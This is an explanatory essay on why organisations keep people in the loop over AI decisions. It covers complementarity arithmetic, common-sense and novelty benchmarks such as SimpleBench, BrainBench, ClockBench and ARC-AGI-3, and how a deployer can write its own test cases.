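# What people can do that AI systems still cannot, and how human-in-the-loop decisions make use of it

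## The case for keeping a person in the decision, and what it assumes

Hospitals, banks, courts and welfare offices use software that predicts, scores or recommends, and they often keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who makes, approves, changes or stops a decision before it takes effect. The usual argument for this is that people can do things the software cannot do well enough. People have common sense, the everyday knowledge of things, people and purposes that speakers leave unsaid because they expect others to have it. They can also take in the whole situation and cope with things nobody planned for. Whether the argument holds for a given system and reviewer has to be tested, so anyone who designs or evaluates such an arrangement needs to break it into claims small enough to check.

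### A sepsis alert and a dialysis catheter

In February 2026 Scientific American reported that a few years earlier a nurse named Adam Hart was helping out in the emergency department at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which early treatment is critical. The charge nurse told Hart to get her into a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were failing, and a large dose of fluid could have overloaded her. Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that when he objected, the supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway. The woman got a slow infusion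 instead only because a nearby physician stepped in.

This is weak evidence of how often such things happen. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in a public register of harms and near misses, lists the alert's developer as unknown and gives no exact date for the episode. There is also a selection problem, since a nurse who dismissed a correct alert and delayed treatment by an hour is unlikely to tell a magazine about it. The alert may well have been right, because dialysis patients do get sepsis, and the catheter changed the treatment she needed. If the woman's dialysis was already in her electronic record, someone could have written the protocol to check for it, and Hart's advantage came from a gap in the software that a programmer could close.

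Still, the case has the elements the general argument needs. The automatic step left out a fact that mattered to the treatment, and a person on the spot noticed it and knew what it meant. He then had to get this information past his own supervisor before it could help the patient, and he nearly failed.

### Who acts if the person does nothing

Hart's alert was decision support, which is software that gives a person a prediction, score or recommendation and leaves the decision to them, though with a mandatory protocol attached, the alert came close to being an order. "Human in the loop" is a wider term that also covers an official who has to approve a payment before it goes out, or an engineer who can block a change to a program. Amazon has reportedly begun to require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to *Why it's hard for humans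 to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times.

In a looser form, which engineers call "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene but doesn't have to. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that loop language hides the difference between this and the stricter form. They trace the phrase to control engineering, where there was an actual loop. A sensor sent readings to a controller, the controller sent commands back to a motor or a valve, and a remote operator could enter the circuit. A decision about a loan or a benefit has no such return path. They also cite a typical definition, in which the person has input "at some level", and call it practically meaningless, which seems fair.

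They more usefully suggest asking whether the software gives its recommendation before or after the person has formed a view, and whether it waits for an instruction or acts unless someone stops it. The second question matters in practice when the reviewer is tired or busy. If the reviewer is inattentive under decision support, the case waits, whereas under monitoring the output takes effect and nobody can tell the reviewer's silence from agreement. Catching errors is therefore a good deal harder for a monitor than for a decision-maker, and evidence that people do it well in one role should not count as evidence that they do it well in the other.

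### From Fitts's list to common sense

The idea that designers should divide work between people and machines according to their different strengths is usually traced to a report on air traffic control. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, edited by Fitts (1951), ten psychologists asked what controllers should do as equipment became more automatic. They considered four roles for the human operator: none, monitoring, performing a few critical functions, and keeping control with better displays and computers. To help choose among these, they listed the strengths of people and of machines.

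| People surpassed the machines of 1951 in | Machines surpassed people in |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing much information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
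| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The reasoning behind the left-hand column is close to what people say today. The psychologists argued that a machine will try only as many kinds of solution as its designer planned for. An experienced controller who meets a new kind of emergency can draw on cases that resemble it, including ones they have only heard about. The psychologists concluded that people were needed above all for "changing situations and unforeseen problems".

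Two cautions in the report are less well known than its list. The first is that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. This was wise, since the report also states that no one had built a machine capable of inductive reasoning, and machine learning now consists roughly of drawing general rules from masses of data. By 1962 Fitts himself was calling the attempt at a list trivial and somewhat misleading. The second caution is against using people as monitors, even though the report is the classic source for the value of human judgement. During long periods of inactivity people become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and a controller cannot take over sensibly in an emergency without having followed the traffic for some time beforehand. Fitts and his co-authors therefore proposed that machines should in general monitor people, for instance by making it impossible to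 assign two aircraft to the same block of space.

Rastogi, Liu and colleagues (2022) give a modern version of the left-hand column in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, writing that machine-learning models lack "commonsense reasoning abilities, cognitive flexibility, and social and contextual knowledge". Their examples differ in what the model lacks. A doctor sees how ill a patient looks, a fact that nobody has coded for the model. People also have an ability the model lacks, which is to learn from very few examples by using their beliefs about cause and effect. A banker may have a broader aim than the model, caring about keeping a client as well as about the risk of default. They also cite a hospital tool whose designers used the past cost of care as a stand-in for how much care a patient needed, which led to worse decisions for Black patients. A clinician who thinks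 about need is answering a different question from the one the tool was designed to answer.

Some of these gaps may close as models improve, so a finding about models from 2022 is weak evidence about a system installed now and needs to be checked again on that system. Other gaps exist because nobody enters a fact into the system, and a more capable model will still lack that fact. Sometimes the fact is easy to supply, and then adding a field to a form may be a better remedy than keeping a person in the decision.

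### Three premises

Put as an argument, the case for a person in the loop on grounds of ability has three premises:

1. The system lacks an ability or a fact on which the right answer depends.
2. The person has that ability or fact, and it bears on this decision.
3. The arrangement lets it change outcomes for the better more often than for the worse.

All three have to hold for the same decision. Most defences of human oversight argue for the first at length and largely assume the other two.

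Testing the first premise requires separate checks of the system's common sense, how it handles novel situations (cases that differ from what it was trained or designed for in a way that affects the right answer), and how much of the situation its inputs capture. A system can pass one check and fail another. For example, even excellent common sense won't help it account for a catheter that is missing from its inputs.

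The second premise is about the particular people who review the decisions. Even if humans in general understand context, a reviewer may not when they have ninety seconds and see the same screen of data as the software. Amnesty International describes a similar case in the Dutch childcare-benefits system. When the algorithm flagged someone as a fraud risk, a civil servant had to review the case by hand, but received no information about why the score was high. The official could still read the file, so the review was not necessarily empty, but they could not check the grounds for the suspicion. Extra information can also be worthless. A judge learns something about a defendant by talking to him, but using that impression may not improve the judge's predictions. Testing the person's judgement against known outcomes would settle whether it helps. The test has to use people with the relevant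 expertise, because, as Rastogi and colleagues point out, some experiments give untrained online workers tasks that need expertise. If those participants add nothing, that is little evidence about trained professionals such as nurses.

Hart's case bears on the third premise. He had the fact and understood what it meant, but was first told to carry on. An arrangement can also fail in the opposite direction, because a person who can correct the system's errors can also replace its correct answers with wrong ones. The relevant evidence comes from experiments and field records of combined decisions, work on how to divide cases between person and system, and work on keeping reviewers attentive and practised, since people tend to accept a system's output without enough checking (automation bias). "More often" is a simplification, because one prevented death outweighs many needless delays. A serious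 evaluation weights errors by the harm they cause.

### Complementarity, and why the overlap of errors matters

Complementarity is the result in which a person and a system together decide better than either would alone. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, write this as a condition on average loss, where loss is any measure of how far decisions fall from the correct answer:

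L(team) < min( L(person), L(system) )

It is important to compare a person working with AI against whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. Many studies find that people do better with AI help than without it, but this doesn't rule out that the AI would have done better still on its own.

Suppose a system gets 85 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and a person gets 75. How much the person can add, if anything, depends on how many of the system's 15 errors they get right, which can't be worked out from these averages. If the person is right on 10 of them, perfect routing, in which every case goes to whichever of the two has it right, would get 95 cases right. If the person is right on only 3, it would get 88.

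| Of 100 cases | Person right on 10 of the system's errors | Person right on 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 72 |
| Only the system right | 20 | 13 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 12 |
| Best possible by routing | 95 | 88 |

With the same two averages, the ceiling could be anywhere from 85, if the person misses everything the system misses, to 100, if they share no errors. If their errors were statistically independent, it would be about 96, so a ceiling of 88 means that the person and the system fail on many of the same cases. A more accurate reviewer can even be less useful. Someone who gets 84 of the 100 cases right, but only 2 of the 15 that the system gets wrong, allows a ceiling of 87. Because the overlap of errors matters more than the person's average, an organisation that picks reviewers on average accuracy may pick the wrong ones.

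Perfect routing is an upper limit, since nobody has a perfect router. In the 95 column, the person and the system disagree on 30 cases, and the system is right in 20 of those. Always following the person when they disagree gives 75, the same score as the person alone. To beat the system's own score of 85, the reviewer's overrides, meaning decisions that depart from the system's recommendation, must correct more cases than they spoil. With 8 good overrides and 6 bad ones, the pair reaches 87. With 8 of each, it scores no better than the system alone, and the organisation has still paid for the reviewer's time. A review of over a hundred studies, cited by Wilson and colleagues, found that in practice combined decisions have on average done worse than the better of the two alone.

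Hemmer and colleagues separate the potential gain from the realised gain in the same way. In their example of 25 decisions, the AI makes 13 errors and the person makes 15, with 5 in common. Choosing the right partner for each decision would remove 8 of the AI's 13 errors. A team that ends with 9 errors has removed 4, or 31% of the 13. They count the 5 shared errors as potentially removable because discussion can produce an answer that neither side started with. For example, a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour, the AI reports no cancer, and an exchange of reasons leads to the correct diagnosis of a benign tumour. Exchanging reasons can therefore correct errors that choosing between the two answers cannot, although a reviewer who only approves or rejects an output has little chance to do this.

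### Reasons that do not rest on ability

Some reasons for involving a person hold even if one of the three premises fails. People may want someone who can answer for a decision and hear a complaint about it, and a patient may consent to treatment only if a clinician takes responsibility for it, however accurate the software is. Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) also makes effective human oversight a legal requirement. The protections that Wilson and colleagues discuss in the EU's data protection regulation apply only where a decision rests "solely on automated processing", which gives an organisation a motive to add a nominal reviewer, since this may take the decision outside those protections. Wilson and colleagues quote the scholar Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm. The Straits Times column cites a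 related worry from the academic Madeleine Clare Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. Accountability, consent and legal duty are good reasons to have a named person with the time and authority to act, but they do not make decisions more accurate, so an organisation that keeps a reviewer for these reasons still needs another protection against error.

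## Checking whether the system lacks common sense

Anyone who keeps a person in the loop to supply common sense should first check whether the system lacks it. Published tests are of limited help because the best models have caught up with people on most of them, and the tests they still fail may have little to do with the decision at hand. A deployer can learn a lot from how these tests work and where they go wrong, but will probably have to write a new one.

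### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Someone who asks a colleague to fetch a coffee doesn't add that it shouldn't be taken from someone else's desk. People rely on many such unstated facts without noticing, which makes them hard to list. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described the wider difficulty with the phrase "We know more than we can tell". Built In's *What Can’t AI Do?* explains that tasks that depend on this tacit knowledge are hard to automate because the people who do them can't state a rule for a programmer to copy.

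Some researchers tried to write the rules down anyway. *The Problem of Algorithmic Common Sense Learning* (Pedwell, 2024) treats Cyc as perhaps the best example. Douglas Lenat launched this project in the 1980s at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American research consortium, and its staff entered everyday facts by hand in a form that a program could reason with. The simplest such form is a graph, in which an arrow marked "causes" might run from "napping" to "energy". Lenat thought such links could express too little, even when they joined three or four things instead of two, according to Communications of the ACM. The arrow leaves out, for instance, that a nap may not give you energy if it was too short or somebody woke you halfway through, and these exceptions have exceptions. After 40 years Cyc held 25 million entries. The computer scientist Peter Denning writes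 that even this was not enough to turn expert systems (programs that apply hand-written rules to specialist problems) into experts (*True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, the publisher's announcement of his book *Turing's Mistake*).

Winograd schemas test for common sense without anyone having to list it. Each is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two and contain an ambiguous pronoun. The standard example is:

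- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" means the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small," "it" means the suitcase. Grammar allows both readings of each sentence, so a reader chooses between them by knowing that a thing has to be smaller than its container. A program that always picks the first noun gets one sentence right and the other wrong, which is no better than guessing.

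Language models, which learn to predict text from huge amounts of it, now do well on this test too. Winograd schemas are one part of SuperGLUE, a set of English-language tests on which the best systems now match or beat people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The models may have learned the everyday knowledge or only regularities in how people write such sentences, and their scores don't show which. Test writers therefore began looking for questions where the familiar pattern leads to the wrong answer.

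### SimpleBench and its nine people

SimpleBench consists of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, some of them trick questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each question has six options, each model answers every question five times, and the score is the average. The prompt tells the model that it always picks "the most realistic answer" and should think step by step. This wording hints that the obvious answer may be unrealistic, and a system at work will not usually get such a hint.

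The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored only 41.7%, but later models quickly closed the gap. A November 2025 copy of the leaderboard lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%, and in June 2026 the newsletter writer Doroshenko recorded Anthropic's Claude Fable at 81.9%. *SimpleBench* (2026), the software company Tabbit's copy of the leaderboard from 8 September 2026, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%, both above the human baseline.

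Tabbit marks those last two figures as unverified, and the introduction on SimpleBench's own site still lists Claude Fable's 81.9% as the best result, which is below the human baseline. But the introduction may be out of date. A year earlier, it still listed o1-preview's 41.7%, although 15 models on the leaderboard below it had done better.

The human average is too uncertain for a three-point difference to matter. It comes from nine native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, who each answered 25 questions, for a total of 225 answers. If those answers were all independent, the average would be uncertain by about five points either way. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The true average could plausibly be 80% or 88%. The results therefore show that the best models are about level with this group. They also did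 not show a human lead when the best model scored 81.9%. The test's creator, Philip, had expected people to do better, and claimed in *Simple Bench*, an early version of the project's page, that English speakers could score over 90%.

### Returning a rental car

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has 100 short questions, five for each of 20 kinds of mistake that models tend to make. In one, a person has to return a rental car to an agency just across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. The person should drive, because the car has to get to the agency. The short distance suggests walking, and the question doesn't mention that the car has to get there because no speaker would think to say so.

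Eight models averaged 40% on the five questions of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-4o got none of them right in any run. Random guessing between the two options would get about half right, so a score of zero means that the model was biased towards the wrong answer. Tang's explanation is that the models have learned that a car must be present for a repair, but they follow the more common pattern instead.

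The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking (a setting that lets it reason at length before answering), scored 80.3% over all 100 questions. Tang also measured consistency, the share of questions a model got right on every run, which was 6 to 16 points lower than accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave the right answer 74.3% of the time but was right on every run for only 58% of the questions. The lower number matters to a deployer because a case normally goes through the system once.

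The models may be less consistent than this. Tang describes ten runs per question, but the results count 300 answers per model, which works out to three runs per question. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time has a 73% chance of getting it right three times in a row, but only a 35% chance of getting it right ten times in a row.

The small numbers also weaken one of Tang's more striking claims, that extended thinking can make common sense worse. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20 percentage points lower with extended thinking on questions about the scope of a word such as "exactly", but with five questions and three runs, that is a difference of three answers out of 15. Tang also acknowledges having no human baseline. Every model got the same three questions wrong in every run, and without people's answers it is impossible to tell whether the models have blind spots or the questions are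 bad.

Tang's models are older than the ones that now lead SimpleBench, and scores rose quickly between generations, from 39.7% for GPT-4o to 70.7% for GPT-5.4. Newer models may also have learned the trick, because the rental-car question is a variant of a question that had already gone viral, about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. When the company Opper AI put that question to 53 models, most recommended walking.

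### Clocks

Reading analogue clocks has remained difficult for longer. ClockBench has 720 questions about 180 clock designs. Some just ask for the time, while others, according to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, involve adding an interval, turning a hand by some angle or converting to another time zone. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that the best model at launch scored 13.3%. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI. Among wrong answers, the median error was three minutes for people, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

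Reading a clock depends partly on eyesight, so ClockBench is weak evidence about common sense in general. It is still useful to compare it with BrainBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 77.3% to 70.7%. On ClockBench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.9%, less than a fifth of GPT-5.4's result. Someone who chose a model by its BrainBench score and then used it to read gauges from photographs would have picked the worse model for the task. Bauer, who distinguishes several meanings of "common sense", warns against letting a technical standard decide what the term means, and the difference between these two rankings is a practical reason to agree.

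### Can common sense be encoded at all?

Denning argues that much tacit knowledge can't be given to a computer, because a computer can only work on what somebody has put into a physical form that it can process, and people can't say what their tacit knowledge consists of. He counts five areas of it: common sense, dealings with other people and the environment, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and culture. A virtuoso violinist, for example, can play beautifully and still be unable to tell a pupil how. Denning thinks language models manipulate words without access to the knowledge that gives the words meaning. In an earlier column, he wrote that people and machines are hard to team up "because machines cannot read the context of use".

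The argument's weak point is its assumption that a machine can't acquire knowledge that people can't write down. Nobody can state the rule by which they recognise a cat, yet programs learned to recognise cats from labelled photographs. Subbarao Kambhampati made this point in Communications of the ACM in 2021, arguing that AI moved from tasks for which people have explicit knowledge to tasks for which they have only tacit knowledge once there was enough data to find the patterns in. Cyc's failure is therefore good evidence against writing common sense out by hand, but little evidence about whether machines can learn it from examples. Denning himself expects neural networks to develop a tacit knowledge of their own that people won't understand. If so, a deployer needs to find out whether this knowledge leads to the same answers as a competent person's, and can test that without settling whether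 the machine understands anything.

His argument is stronger for knowledge that text and pictures rarely capture, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford HAI, although they succeed at 89.4% of a set of simulated ones.

Other researchers argue that people's ability has been overestimated. Dentella and colleagues reported in 2024 that people did much better than language models on short puzzles about, for example, who had kissed whom. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, gave the same puzzles to 120 people online. The half who could look back at the statements while answering got 85.2% right, and the half who saw each question only after the statement had disappeared got 73.0%. GPT-4 scored 81%, and OpenAI's later o1 got everything right.

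Goldberg and colleagues prefer the version in which people can't reread, arguing that people mostly reread when they have failed to understand. The version that allows rereading seems more relevant to human oversight, because a caseworker can look at the file again. GPT-4 beats people only when they can't reread, while o1 beats them in both versions.

The puzzles are also an odd measure of common sense. In one, Mary kisses Cleo and Alice, and the solver has to say whether Mary was kissed. The expected answer is no, although in ordinary life people often return a kiss. Kissing, hugging or greeting was the subject of 40% of the puzzles, and both people and the weaker models did worse on these. The scoring counted an everyday inference as a mistake, yet someone who handles insurance claims or benefit applications often needs to make that kind of inference. A perfect score is therefore evidence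 of careful literal reading more than of common sense.

On the whole, the evidence is against the general claim that AI systems lack common sense, at least for short written questions. But it isn't evidence that a particular system has common sense in the work it is used for.

### What a pass shows about open-ended work

Matt Turek of DARPA, the American defence research agency, told Communications of the ACM that multiple-choice questions are less informative than tasks in which the system has to produce an answer itself. A list of options includes the right answer and reveals that there is something to decide. Multiple-choice tests are common partly because open answers are harder to score in bulk.

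At work, nobody points out to an AI system which everyday facts matter. For example, a model that writes letters for a pension fund might address a letter confirming a man's death to the man himself. If asked, the model would almost certainly have said that dead people can't read letters, but nothing in the task prompted it to use that fact. Long tasks offer many chances for this kind of mistake. If everyday knowledge matters at 20 points in a task, and the system handles each correctly 95% of the time, it completes the task without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20, assuming the mistakes are independent).

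Scores on longer work are much lower. Surge AI, which publishes the tax-work benchmark *DAYJOB*, also publishes a coding test called sudo L7. Its 60 tasks include spotting hidden risks and recognising when technically correct code should not be released. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 50.6%, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 32.2% and GPT-6 Astra 31.1%. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional workflows listed by Snorkel AI, the leading model passed 38.2%. Low scores on such tasks may come from a lack of engineering skill or specialist knowledge rather than a lack of common sense, and Surge AI is a data vendor reporting on its own test. Still, these results make it unsafe to infer from 86% on SimpleBench that a model will handle a long task sensibly.

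### Writing a test from one's own cases

A deployer needs to know whether a particular system, with its particular instructions, makes foolish mistakes on the organisation's own cases. This question is narrower than the one researchers ask, so it is easier to answer. The deployer can learn more about it from a few dozen test cases written in-house than from a public leaderboard.

Asking staff to list their common sense will not produce good cases because, as Polanyi argued, people know more than they can tell. It works better to ask what a clever new colleague got wrong in their first month, and to go through complaints and near misses. Each case can follow the Winograd format, with two versions that differ in one decisive fact. Suppose a hospital uses a system to draft instructions for patients going home. After a head injury, the standard letter says that another adult should stay with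 the patient for 24 hours. In one version, the notes say that the patient lives alone, and in the other, that she lives with her sister. The system should flag a problem in the first version and leave the letter unchanged in the second. Using both versions also lets the tester catch a system that flags everything. The system must be given the decisive fact, or the case tests its inputs and not its common sense.

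Before anyone runs the system, two members of staff should separately write down the right answer to each case, then drop the cases on which they can't agree. Even professional test writers make mistakes, and Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in all nine widely used benchmarks it examined.

The tester then runs every case several times through the system as installed, with its real prompt and documents. Three runs have only a 27% chance of catching an error that occurs one time in ten, while ten runs have a 65% chance. Repetition won't reveal a mistake the system makes every time, because the answers will all agree, so the tester can catch it only by working out the right answer beforehand. In *Claude Fable 5*, the blogger 3h4x (2026) ran home-made questions three times each on two models. One question altered a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10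 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. In the altered version the bat costs a dollar, so the ball costs 10 cents. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 5 all three times.

Testing more cases is usually more useful than running the same cases more times. Even if the system gets all 60 of 60 different cases right, its true failure rate on similar cases could be as high as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The rate could be higher on cases that nobody thought of.

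Testers should score answers according to how the organisation will use them. Four of the eight failures that 3h4x counted for Opus were answers with stray reasoning mixed in. A human reader would ignore the stray reasoning, but it would break a program that reads the output. Testers also have to check which model replied. When Anthropic's safety filters flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5, the company's own apps passed it to Claude Opus 4.8 and noted the switch only in a separate log, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

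Staff should answer the same cases, with the time and the screen they normally have, and with ordinary cases mixed in so that they don't expect a catch. This shows whether the "obvious" answers really are obvious to the people who would have to spot them. It also shows which of the system's errors staff would correct. *CREATE* (2026) made such a comparison with 80 picture puzzles, which people and eleven models both tried to solve:

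| Of 80 puzzles | Number |
|---|---|
| Solved by at least one person and at least one model | 30 |
| Solved only by people | 26 |
| Solved only by models | 9 |
| Solved by nobody | 15 |

The count of 26 puzzles includes every puzzle that at least one participant solved, and a single reviewer would have solved fewer. The result is still encouraging for anyone who wants people to catch what models miss, but a deployer should look at each reviewer's answers separately.

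A second model may be a poor substitute for these people. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li et al., 2026) tested nine models on 255 puzzles written by people. The best, GPT-6.1, solved 74.8%. The models tended to fail on the same puzzles. When the researchers combined models to cover as many puzzles as possible, the second-best model added only one solution.

Finally, the tester should rerun the whole set whenever the supplier changes the model or anyone changes the prompt or settings, and should compare the results case by case, because totals can hide new failures. With extended thinking, GPT-5.4 gained 3.3 points on BrainBench overall but lost 4 of its 15 answers on everyday physics. The tester should keep the cases private so that future models can't learn the answers, and should add new ones as real mistakes turn up. If an updated system no longer fails any case that staff get right, the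 organisation can't keep citing common sense as its reason for keeping the reviewer, and should find out whether it has another.

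## Checking how the system copes with situations it has not met

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzle games that untrained people have solved. A deployer can infer little from the scores about how a particular system will handle an odd benefit claim or a delivery to a flooded street, partly because situations can be new in different ways. In spring 2026 the leading AI models scored below 1%, which seemed to support keeping people in the loop to deal with unforeseen situations, but by September one model had scored 99.9%.

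### Three kinds of novelty

Suppose an employment office uses a model to estimate each claimant's chance of finding work within six months, so that staff can spend more time on the people with poor chances.

A situation can be new to the system because it combines familiar things in a rare way. One example is a 58-year-old surgeon who has just arrived as a refugee. The office's records cover many older people, many refugees and quite a few doctors, but almost nobody who is all three. He can't practise until a medical board recognises his licence, so a qualification that normally shortens a job search doesn't help him much yet.

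The world can change after a system is trained. Suppose welders in the region used to find work within weeks, and then the largest car plant closes and 2,000 people start looking for jobs at once. Each welder's file looks the same as before, but the pattern the system learned no longer holds.

In one situation that nobody listed, a fault in the national register gives two women the same identity number, and one woman's wages appear in the file of the other, who is unemployed. The model then rates her as hardly needing help. A person has to correct the record, because the model can only return a probability.

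More records, or some reasoning about medical licences, would help the system handle the surgeon's case. For the welders, it needs recent data. No amount of data about job searches will help in the register case, because the model was built to answer a question that no longer makes sense for that file.

Unusual combinations of facts are also more common than they sound. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways, so an archive of 100,000 people contains less than a tenth of the possible combinations. Most of the missing combinations are harmless because they don't change the answer, but nobody knows beforehand which ones do.

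### Why a narrow predictor can be confidently wrong

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the cases it now meets. If x stands for what is in a file and y for the outcome, the data a model learns from have a joint distribution with two parts:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

P(x) describes which files come in, and P(y | x) describes what happens to people with a given file. If more welders register but each one's prospects stay the same, only P(x) changes, and the model's estimates may still be good. The plant closure also changes P(y | x). If 80% of welders used to find work in time and now 30% do, the model will still estimate 80%. Software that monitors incoming files would at most detect the increase in welders, and the office would have to wait six months for outcomes that show the estimates are wrong, while a caseworker who reads the local paper would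 know about the closure the day it happened.

The surgeon shows a different way to be wrong. A simple predictor adds up a weight for each fact in the file and turns the total, z, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a model estimates a surgeon's chance of finding work by adding +2 for a medical qualification, +1 for long experience and −1 for recent arrival. His total is 2, which corresponds to an estimated chance of 88%. His real chance may be closer to 10%, but the model has no weight for this combination of facts because it had hardly any cases to learn one from. It would return 88% whether the training data held ten thousand such surgeons or none, so a rule that passes only low-confidence cases to a person could miss him. More flexible models can learn how facts interact, but they too need examples.

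Developers often find out late that a system copes badly with situations it has not met. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle games, describes the usual reason in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026): a model can memorise particular features of its training examples instead of learning general, causal patterns. It then does well in development but badly in use, and the developers' tests don't reveal the problem when the test cases closely resemble the training cases.

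### Reasoning about a new case without remembering it

A general language model could probably work out the licensing problem from a written description of the surgeon's file, because it has learned from a great deal of text about how doctors qualify. It could point out that a record showing an unemployed woman with a full salary needs checking. It can also apply a new rule given in its instructions. It does all of this within its context, the text it can take into account at one time.

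But it usually doesn't retain what people teach it. Answering questions doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so an explanation a caseworker gives on Monday is gone when she opens a new session on Tuesday. A new colleague would remember at least some of it. A language model can use the explanation in later sessions only if someone adds it to the instructions, the software stores it and feeds it back in, or the supplier trains a new version on it.

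*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, described an experimental feature for Codex, the company's coding tool. Earlier models summarised a long session whenever their context filled up, and each summary could lose details such as why a fix had failed. Astra can instead keep notes from one context to the next and search the earlier ones. This improves record-keeping and makes later work on a long project more likely to benefit from earlier failures, but it doesn't change the underlying model.

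For a deployer, notes have an advantage over training because staff can read them and delete the bad ones. Staff need to do this, since a wrong note can affect every later case. To check what an installed system retains, staff can correct a mistake, open a new session the next day and present a similar case with different names.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 games ask

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a task. Each of its 135 games shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures so that players have to rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

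About ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers accepted it only if at least two of these people finished every level on their first encounter with it. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that every game met this standard.

The score rewards learning quickly as well as winning. If people who finished a level typically needed h actions and the model needed a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with at most a small bonus for using fewer. A model that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and the testers stop a model that has used five times as many. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first is worth 1/21 of the total, so a model that completed only the first level of every such game, as efficiently as people, would score about 4.8%. At launch in March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored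 0.50%, so it must have failed or wasted many moves even on most of the introductory levels.

### Three recurring errors

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looks at how the next two models failed. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The foundation collected 160 of their runs, used AI coding tools to compare the models' reasoning with a written solution for each game, and checked the findings by hand.

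The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out how it helped. In one game, Opus found within six moves that one key turned a container and another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target picture.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks, and wasted its moves testing that idea.

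Sometimes winning a level reinforced a wrong theory about the game. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions on the theory that clicking teleported its character. The theory was wrong, but the level was easy enough to finish anyway. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking on targets. The same thing could easily happen in an office, where an agent that files its first invoice correctly for the wrong reason will probably be given more invoices and may apply the same faulty reasoning to them.

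Both models scored very low, but they failed in different ways. Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often named the right one among several and then failed to act on it. A reviewer would probably spot GPT-5.5's kind of failure more easily, because an agent looks more lost when it keeps changing its plan than when it sticks to a wrong one.

### How much of the failure lay in the set-up

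Scores began to rise in July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for that model on 24 July. Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of its own models' low scores to the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of cutting it, the model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

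OpenAI had an interest in this result, and the public games are open for anyone to study and easier than the private ones used for official scores. Still, the explanation is plausible, because a model that loses its reasoning after each move will have trouble turning observations into a theory. This casts some doubt on ARC Prize's diagnosis of the earlier models. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between models fair.

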